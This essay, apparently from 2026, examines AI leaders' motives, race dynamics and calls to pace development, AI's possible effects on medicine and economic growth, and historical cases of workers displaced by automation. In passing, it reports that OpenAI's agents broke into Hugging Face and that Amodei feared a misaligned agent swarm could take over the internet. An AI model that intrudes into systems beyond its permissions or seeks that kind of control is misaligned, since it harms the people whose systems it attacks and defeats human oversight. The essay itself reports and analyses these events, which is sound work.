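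Rationalists and singularitarians disagree about AGI. Yudkowsky, who is as central to both movements as anyone, now campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence. If the same ideas lead one person to found a laboratory and another to demand its closure, the ideas alone can't explain why the laboratory was founded. They may explain why both people took superintelligence seriously long before most others did. Ideology could also matter more for some individuals, such as Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Musk, Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first.

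### The race argument

The builders say that worried people go fast because stopping alone would achieve nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this situation, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two companies, A and B, and that higher numbers stand for results a company prefers.

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
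|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A speeds up** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by speeding up, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B speeds up. The same is true for B, so both speed up and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or reckless.

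The argument depends heavily on the numbers, though. Suppose both companies think racing leads to disaster, which they value at 0. If A expects B to speed up, A should slow down, since slowing down is worth 1 and racing is worth 0. So a builder who thinks the race could kill everyone needs a further premise to justify racing, usually that a careless rival would cause the same disaster alone, in which case A's restraint would save nobody. Whether that premise is true depends on how close and how careless the rival is.

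An outside rule can also change the numbers. A penalty of 2 for speeding up lowers the 4 to 2 and the 2 to 0, so each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does. A company that sincerely makes the race argument should therefore want such a rule. The argument may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but it doesn't excuse lobbying against a rule that would bind everyone or skipping precautions that would take a few days, and it doesn't explain a $30 billion stake.

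Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Musk that the enormous value of AGI rewards whoever develops it first, and that a handful of companies might come to control most of the world's economic activity. With so much at stake, he said, safety may become "a secondary consideration". He called making AI safe "an unsolved scientific problem", and said that for now "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". Under cross-examination he accepted that if Tesla was developing AGI, as OpenAI's side suggested, the same incentives would apply to Musk.

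Russell was explaining the companies' behaviour, not excusing it. A company can feel that it has to race and be wrong about how much room it has to slow down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the company had paused its own model training. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safe, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Both men were describing their own good behaviour, and delaying a product is not the same as slowing the research behind it, but both companies survived.

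### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

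According to the table, worried players would ask for this. But signing didn't require much sacrifice. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, gave up more for his views. In September he left the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

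A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace. He said that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

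Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This is a real concession, because outsiders might find something embarrassing, and it would help with the prisoner's dilemma by letting each company check what the others are doing. But it doesn't slow AI development. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the slowdown he wanted would do little harm to Anthropic's business.

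The other leaders replied within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports all four responses.

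Zuckerberg refused to join, arguing that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace, and that liability for harm gives it further reason to. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Competitors who agree to slow down may also look like a cartel, and *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four of Meta's rivals now face an antitrust suit on much the same grounds that Zuckerberg gave. This risk gives companies a respectable reason to wait for legislation before coordinating, but no reason to delay their own safety work, and Altman said as much, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

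Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He says the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers pay them properly, they will depend on those backers. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a precedent, can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them.

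The point about pay is good, but the point about self-interest is weaker, because a rule can help Anthropic and still be a good rule. Karpf also accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That became harder to argue in November, when Amodei proposed giving the government power to block training. Altman and Brockman also published a call for limits that day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, took this to mean that the builders don't trust themselves to control what they are making.

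Karpf's remark about going public counts against his own ranking of the builders. He believes Amodei has a conscience and says the same cannot be said of Altman. Yet Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic filed to go public in October. Judged by this costly decision alone, Altman comes out ahead. But a company can postpone a share sale for many reasons, and staying private also lets OpenAI disclose much less.

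### The founders' pledge and mixed motives

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, *Fortune* reported after the October filing. If they keep the promise, it will be one of the largest financial sacrifices anyone in the industry has made, and strong evidence that getting rich is not their main aim. The pledge is less strict than the standard Molo applied to Brockman, since $29 billion of $30 billion is about 97 per cent.

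The pledge leaves some incentives in place. A founder with a $10 billion stake would keep $2 billion, and would keep more if the company grew. A founder who wants to do good with the other 80 per cent also has a reason to make it as large as possible. The pledge is no evidence against a love of power, because the founders can give the shares away without losing control of the company. It is also no evidence either way about rivalry or curiosity, which people can satisfy without being rich.

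Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Such choices are the best evidence of motives, because an outsider can learn which reason matters more only when the reasons conflict. Usually they don't. A better model brings treatments closer, raises the share price, beats a rival and satisfies somebody's curiosity, so building it is consistent with every explanation. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI had to weigh a nonprofit mission against money and control, and their private records show that they cared about all three. In 2026 the conflict is between caution and staying ahead, and so far the leaders have mostly offered to slow down together.

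The stated aims therefore explain fairly well why these people chose AI, but rather poorly how fast they go or how much of the proceeds they keep. A patient whom AI cures need not care whether the builder wanted to help her or to win, but motives matter much more for decisions that the builders still make themselves, such as when to stop. Amodei's promise to stop would take effect only if he concluded that nobody can build AI safely, and he would have to reach that conclusion while running a company whose value depends on safe AI being possible.

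## How far could it reduce disease, early death and poverty?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, gives the most detailed account of what AI could do for health. He predicts that in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, medicine will make as much progress as human biologists would otherwise make in fifty to a hundred years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Powerful AI, as he defines it, is more than AGI and close to superintelligence. It would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

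### The compressed 21st century

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much faster a task would go if whoever was doing it were smarter. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. The returns are high for proving a theorem and close to zero for waiting while bacteria grow.

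He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence. Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments slow change, sometimes for good reasons. Nothing can break the laws of physics. Intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

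Despite these limits, Amodei expects medicine to advance ten times as fast. He thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, and that talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers keep making them, often in small projects that nobody expected much from, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI biologists could pursue many at once. Amodei doesn't predict more than a tenfold speedup because some experiments have to follow others, and he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

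He gives too little support for the claim about talent. Successful researchers also get the best laboratories and the most money, which helps them succeed again. Biologists worked out what CRISPR was for partly because databases by then held enough virus DNA to compare it with, so a shortage of data also contributed to the delay.

Amodei says he did not use a rigorous method to draw up his list of likely results. It includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, curing most mental illness, preventing Alzheimer's and cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. Fifty years at that pace would cut them by 64 per cent and a century by 87 per cent, so even compressing a full century of such progress would not achieve the 95 per cent cut in deaths.

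His boldest prediction is a human lifespan of 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and he extends the trend. But much of that gain came from saving children, who then had most of a lifetime ahead of them. Curing an 80-year-old of cancer adds far fewer years, so reaching 150 would mean slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges the difference and relies on the trend anyway. (Whether so long a life would be worth having is a separate question.)

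He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the end of the compressed century between 2031 and 2036. It is too early to say he was wrong about the dates, but his account of the limits has held up well. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that AI agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's old mathematical problems a month, but that most AI discoveries had come in fields where answers can be checked relatively quickly. Answers in medicine take longer to check. Even where biological data exist, they have proved awkward to use. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* gives the example of an agent that takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, which can invalidate all its later conclusions.

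A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious. Amodei seems to assume that AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, and the critic sees no reason why it would stop there. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably keep improving itself, but that this will matter less and less because other things will be holding science back.

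### Why faster analysis is not enough

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with seven spent on analysis and design and three on trials in people. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up each part.

| Analysis | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 3 years | 10 years | none |
| 0.7 years | 3 years | 3.7 years | 2.7 times |
| Instantaneous | 3 years | 3 years | 3.3 times |
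| 0.7 years | 1 year | 1.7 years | 5.9 times |
| Instantaneous | 1 year | 1 year | 10 times |

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its newest model had sped up "aspects of the drug design process by around ten times", according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. If a ten-year programme consisted of seven years of analysis and three of trials, speeding up all the analysis that much would still leave it taking 3.7 years. Many real drugs spend longer than three years in trials. With three years of analysis and seven of trials, even instantaneous analysis would make the programme only 1.4 times as fast.

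Amodei's tenfold increase refers to the rate of discovery across biology, so he could reply that AI would run many programmes at once. Patients would still wait three years for the first drug, but they might then get ten together. This reply is good but incomplete, because ten programmes would still need ten sets of volunteers, nurses and clinics, and AI does not increase the supply of those.

So much depends on shortening the trials, and Amodei assumes that a drug could get through in about a year. He blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small benefit. Detecting an effect half as large generally takes about four times as many patients. If AI designed much better drugs, researchers could test them on far fewer people, and regulators could decide sooner. Regulators approved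 the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. Better simulations and animal models could also weed out failures before human trials.

The wait for results is harder to eliminate. A trial can show within 16 weeks whether a psoriasis drug clears the skin, but it might take decades to show that a drug against ageing helps people live longer. Researchers could avoid that wait if they found a biological marker that changed early and reliably predicted lifespan. But they would have to check its reliability against how long people actually lived, which would bring back some of the wait.

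### The medical evidence of 2026

The best recent evidence that AI helps patients comes from a breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned the women to two equal groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI system that sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them alone. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara, which only reads breast images.

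Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and epocrates reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The trial mainly measured how many cancers turned up between screenings, which are often more dangerous. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, or about one fewer of these cancers for every 4,800 women screened.

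A difference that small could be chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was at least not appreciably worse than a second radiologist, and AI passed. The trial did not show that AI saves lives, but it does show that a hospital can screen as well with much less labour. Earlier results had put the reduction in reading work at 44 per cent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The researchers also had to follow the women for two years to count the later cancers, and a cleverer AI could not have shortened that wait.

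The drug with the best results of 2026 is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis. Its maker, Takeda, compared it with a placebo and an existing drug in two large late-stage trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what (Dermatology Times, 2025). More than half the patients improved by at least 90 per cent on a standard scale, and about 30 per cent had clear skin (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). A third trial gave 606 adults either zasocitinib or a rival pill, Sotyktu. After 16 weeks, more than 35 per cent of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu (chemXplore, *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head*, 2026). In July, AJMC (2026) still described the pill as investigational, with an application to regulators to come.

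These numbers are impressive for patients, but it is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Awesome Capital's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026) calls the pill "AI-designed", but the company that first developed the molecule relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. Sotyktu acts on the same protein, so chemists already knew which protein to target. Computers helped them make a better drug, which is useful but far short of discovering what causes Alzheimer's.

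The discovery that comes closest to Amodei's prediction is also the most disputed. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said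 it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

If Claude found the system independently, it did in a day what had occupied a skilled team for much longer. If it didn't, the episode is weak evidence that AI can discover things by itself. Either way, nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. Biologists were in a similar position with CRISPR in the 1980s, when they had seen the odd repeats but had no use for them. Amodei's theory predicts that AI will shorten delays like the 25 years that followed, and this discovery could become a fair test of that.

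### The case for explosive growth

AI's effect on poverty depends partly on economic growth, which also helps medicines reach people by making clinics, roads and clean water easier to afford. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year, which is about ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries.

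Their main argument is that AI would restore a feedback loop in economic growth. An economy with twice as many workers and machines should produce about twice as much. Some of the extra output can pay for research, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. That pays for still more machines and research. Today the loop is broken because richer countries don't have more children, so the number of workers doesn't grow with output. With AI, a company could spend its profits on more AI workers.

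In their model, output is Y = AK^β, where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If doubling the machines doubles output, β is 1. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and American data suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises A by only about a quarter (a factor of 2^0.32). Growth keeps accelerating as long as 0.32 + β is greater than 1, so β can be as low as about 0.7.

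Explosive growth might not need new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for an AI worker as productive as the average American could cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year just by adding AI workers. The estimate relies on a rough guess about how much computing a human brain does, and assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain. Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would make output surge, though perhaps only temporarily.

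They take several objections seriously, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They criticize many others for lacking numbers, because without them nobody can tell whether a given obstacle would hold growth to 25 per cent or to 3 per cent.

### The bottleneck case

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has supplied some of the missing numbers. He had earlier set out the basic mechanism with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The paper starts from an observation by the economist William Baumol. When farming became far more productive, food became cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy, while people spent more of their money on services that had barely improved. Growth therefore depends increasingly on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of the paper's examples, machines take over a fixed fraction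 of the remaining human tasks every year, forever, yet growth only stays steady. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, if some part of research still needs people.

This argument has some historical support. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion. Jones thinks growth could speed up, but expects "weak links" to delay most of the gains. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, since someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one.

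*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much richer a country would be if machines became infinitely productive at part of its work. If that part makes up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Here σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. The lower σ is, the more the least productive kinds of work limit total output.

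| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which free and unlimited thinking would raise output by about 19 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites this figure from the published version of Jones's article. The gain seems very small for a country of geniuses, but the table shows that it depends heavily on σ. A somewhat higher value would more than triple output.

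The calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines keep taking over more tasks. If automation continues in its historical pattern, average incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be at the old growth rate. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still have to do some essential tasks. They warn that the numbers may change. One input comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

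Even in the bottleneck model, growth explodes once machines can do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously they take weak links. Most of the remaining disagreement is about when automation will arrive. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses, because it predicts earlier automation.

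The bottleneck argument looks stronger for the next decade or so. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, and a company cannot copy an electrician the way it copies software. The argument is less convincing over the long run, since good enough robots would remove many of these bottlenecks. In the meantime, growth may be the wrong thing to measure. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than anything AI does to total output. Infinite software and a cure for Alzheimer's might add similar amounts to national income, but most families would readily choose the cure.

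### Would poor countries share in it?

Amodei is much less confident about poverty than about disease. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. The best precedent is the growth of about 10 per cent a year that several East Asian countries sustained in the late twentieth century. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy as saying that ten years at 20 per cent would produce about as much growth as ninety years at the usual 2 per cent.

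Amodei says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. From his starting figure of about $2,000 a head, income would reach $5,000 after five years and a little over $12,000 after ten, which is roughly China's current level. But the region's population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year, which would reduce the ten-year figure to less than $10,000. The dream scenario therefore falls slightly short of the result he wants, although it would still be the fastest escape from poverty in history.

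Health gains could reach poor countries faster than wealth. People can catch malaria repeatedly, so health workers have to keep returning to the same villages to treat it, whereas a vaccine that worked after one dose would need a single visit. Health campaigns eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, while many countries were still poor. AI that reads scans could help a hospital with one radiologist, if the hospital has a scanner and can treat the cancers the AI finds.

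But many people already die of diseases that doctors know how to prevent or cure. They die for lack of money, staff or honest government, and Amodei's own framework implies that more intelligence would help them less. The philosophy paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would solve problems such as poverty. Amodei does suggest some ways, such as better logistics and AI finance ministers, though he admits that governments might not want such ministers.

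Companies also have to decide which diseases to work on. Anthropic has announced a programme to find drugs for neglected diseases, which ordinary drug companies avoid because the patients can't pay much. R&D World reports that one of Anthropic's leaders did not say what the company would do with any promising drug it found. Even if a drug were cheap to discover, someone would have to pay for the trials and then buy the drug. Governments and charities could do both now for drugs already discovered.

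### Would narrower AI be enough?

The clearest medical success of 2026 came from a program that only reads mammograms, and specialized software played a large part in developing the psoriasis pill. Amodei would reply that such tools only help with pieces of research. He wants a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments and directs the people or robots who carry them out. That requires a fairly general system, and if he is right about talent, it would find treatments that narrow tools would miss.

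It is harder to see why faster drug development would require superintelligence. In the ten-year drug programme, AI that makes analysis ten times as fast cuts the total to 3.7 years, and AI that makes analysis instantaneous cuts it to 3, a difference of a little over eight months. A superintelligence might shorten the programme much further by finding drugs so effective, or simulations so accurate, that the trials themselves became short. But that is only a hope, and by Amodei's account trials are the part of medicine where intelligence helps least. A person who is already ill might still value those eight months greatly, which is one reason people disagree about how much risk to accept for faster progress.

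Poverty is different because explosive growth needs machines that can do most of the work in an economy, which narrow tools can't. These machines still wouldn't have to be far cleverer than people. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 machine worker is only as productive as an average American, and their argument works because there could be so many of these workers.

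## Who gained and who lost when earlier work was automated?

Machines that could do most of an economy's work would make it much richer, but they would not guarantee that the people who used to do the work would benefit. The best-known early case is British cotton. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795, with powered machines. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe what happened to the people who made the yarn and the cloth.

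### The handloom weavers

The spinning machines put many home spinners out of work, and workers rioted against them in 1779. But the machines also made yarn cheap and plentiful, which made weaving more valuable. Weaving was easy to learn and a home loom cost little, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

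By contrast, when power looms arrived, handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Pay in the cotton factories stayed at about 120 pence, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning about a fifth less. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds around 1820.

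The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson mostly blame, can't fully explain the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Pay was already falling in the first decade of the nineteenth century, when a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. In 1820 only 11,000 people worked in weaving factories, against 240,000 handloom weavers. The number of handloom weavers had grown by nearly a third since 1806, even as their pay collapsed, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall. Power looms contributed more later, as their number in Britain rose from about 14,000 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833. By 1830 a weaver's weekly pay was down to 75 pence.

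The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Knitters there accepted the stocking frame, which they had used for generations, but they wanted employers to pay the customary rates and stop using wide frames and untrained workers to make shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted to keep out the machines that replaced them, and crowds in Lancashire attacked power looms. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers had few other ways to bargain, since unions were illegal and fewer than one man in ten could vote. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

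The weavers also lost control over their day. At home they decided when to work and how hard, and they sold cloth rather than their labour. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that in these households "work did not prevent conversation or singing". Factories had fixed hours and close supervision, and owners in the same area often agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. Some weavers surely chose starvation wages at home instead, and Hobsbawm thought tens of thousands did because they hated the factory so much. But most had little choice, because there were few factory jobs in weaving and owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. If autonomy is part of a good life, the weavers lost even more than the wage figures show.

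In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying that his opinion had changed considerably.

### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that most other workers gained very little for about sixty years, which makes the weavers' losses harder to accept. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the period was ending.

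| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen's figures show no growth in real wages between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Capital owners' share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40.

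Allen explains both halves of the table with one mechanism. The new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Capitalists invested part of their profits in more machines and buildings. By about the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the technology, and from then on wages rose along with output. Other historians blame the pause in wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these were incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them.

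Economic historians disagree about parts of this. Gregory Clark argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen estimates, which would make workers the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing. Acemoglu and Johnson list several estimates of the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833, ranging from 8 to 40 per cent. Even the highest is only about half a per cent a year.

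Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but doubts that capitalists took the difference, because he finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both findings can be true because workers don't buy only what they make. Suppose a mill worker's output doubles, the price of cloth halves and the wage stays the same. The worker still receives the same share of what the cloth sells for, but is hardly better off if nearly all the wage goes on bread and rent. Crafts and Allen disagree about who got the money, but they agree that most workers' living standards rose much more slowly than output.

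### Old tasks and new ones

Weavers gained from spinning machines and lost from power looms. A model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) helps explain why. It treats production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of income (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so the economy grows and demand for the remaining human tasks rises (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect).

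Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, and each task earns a tenth of total income. People do eight of the tasks, and then machines take over two of those eight.

| | Total income | Tasks people do | Workers' income | Pay per worker | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £1,000 | 8 of 10 | £800 | £8.00 | £200 |
| Machines take two tasks, income rises 10% | £1,100 | 6 of 10 | £660 | £6.60 | £440 |
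| Machines take two tasks, income rises 50% | £1,500 | 6 of 10 | £900 | £9.00 | £600 |
| As in the second row, plus five new human tasks | £1,100 | 11 of 15 | £807 | £8.07 | £293 |

In the second row, the economy is 10 per cent richer and its workers are 17.5 per cent poorer. Workers gain only if total income rises by more than a third, as in the third row, and even then their pay rises by an eighth while the owners' income triples. So the machines that hurt workers most are those that are just good enough to replace them but save little money. In the last row, five new tasks raise pay to slightly above its original level, even if they add nothing to total income.

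Hand weaving expanded enormously in the 1780s because cheap yarn raised demand for it. After 1800, cotton workers had no comparable new task to move into, and Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks became widespread in Britain only after about 1850. Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the model to the slowdown in American employment growth over the three decades before 2019. They attribute the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

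They infer the new tasks from data on labour's share of each industry's income, without observing the tasks. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new work directly. They collected the new job titles that appeared between 1940 and 2018 and linked them to census records on individual workers. They also linked occupations to patents, separating inventions that automate a job's tasks from those that make its output more useful or valuable. Autor told MIT News that about six in ten of the jobs Americans do now did not exist in 1940 (*Most work is new work, US census data shows*).

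That is strong evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work for machines to use up. But it doesn't show that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. The new jobs have also become more unequal. Until about 1980, new work appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. The published version of *New Frontiers* (2024) adds that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than it did before, while the effect of inventions that raise demand has not grown to compensate.

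### The telephone operators

Researchers have to follow workers individually to learn what happened to those who lost the old jobs. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traces American telephone operators in this way. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, introduced dial telephones in over half of the network, which let callers make their own connections.

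AT&T switched to dial one city at a time, and the timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that hadn't. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

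Historians usually lose track of women in old censuses when the women marry and change their names. Feigenbaum and Gross avoided this problem by using family trees from a genealogy website. They compared each operator with similar working women in her neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that still connected calls by hand. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 or 6 per cent less than those of their counterparts in cities without dial. Many operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, so these averages understate the harm to a woman who had wanted to stay. The Women's Bureau reported in 1933 that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had work a year later, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

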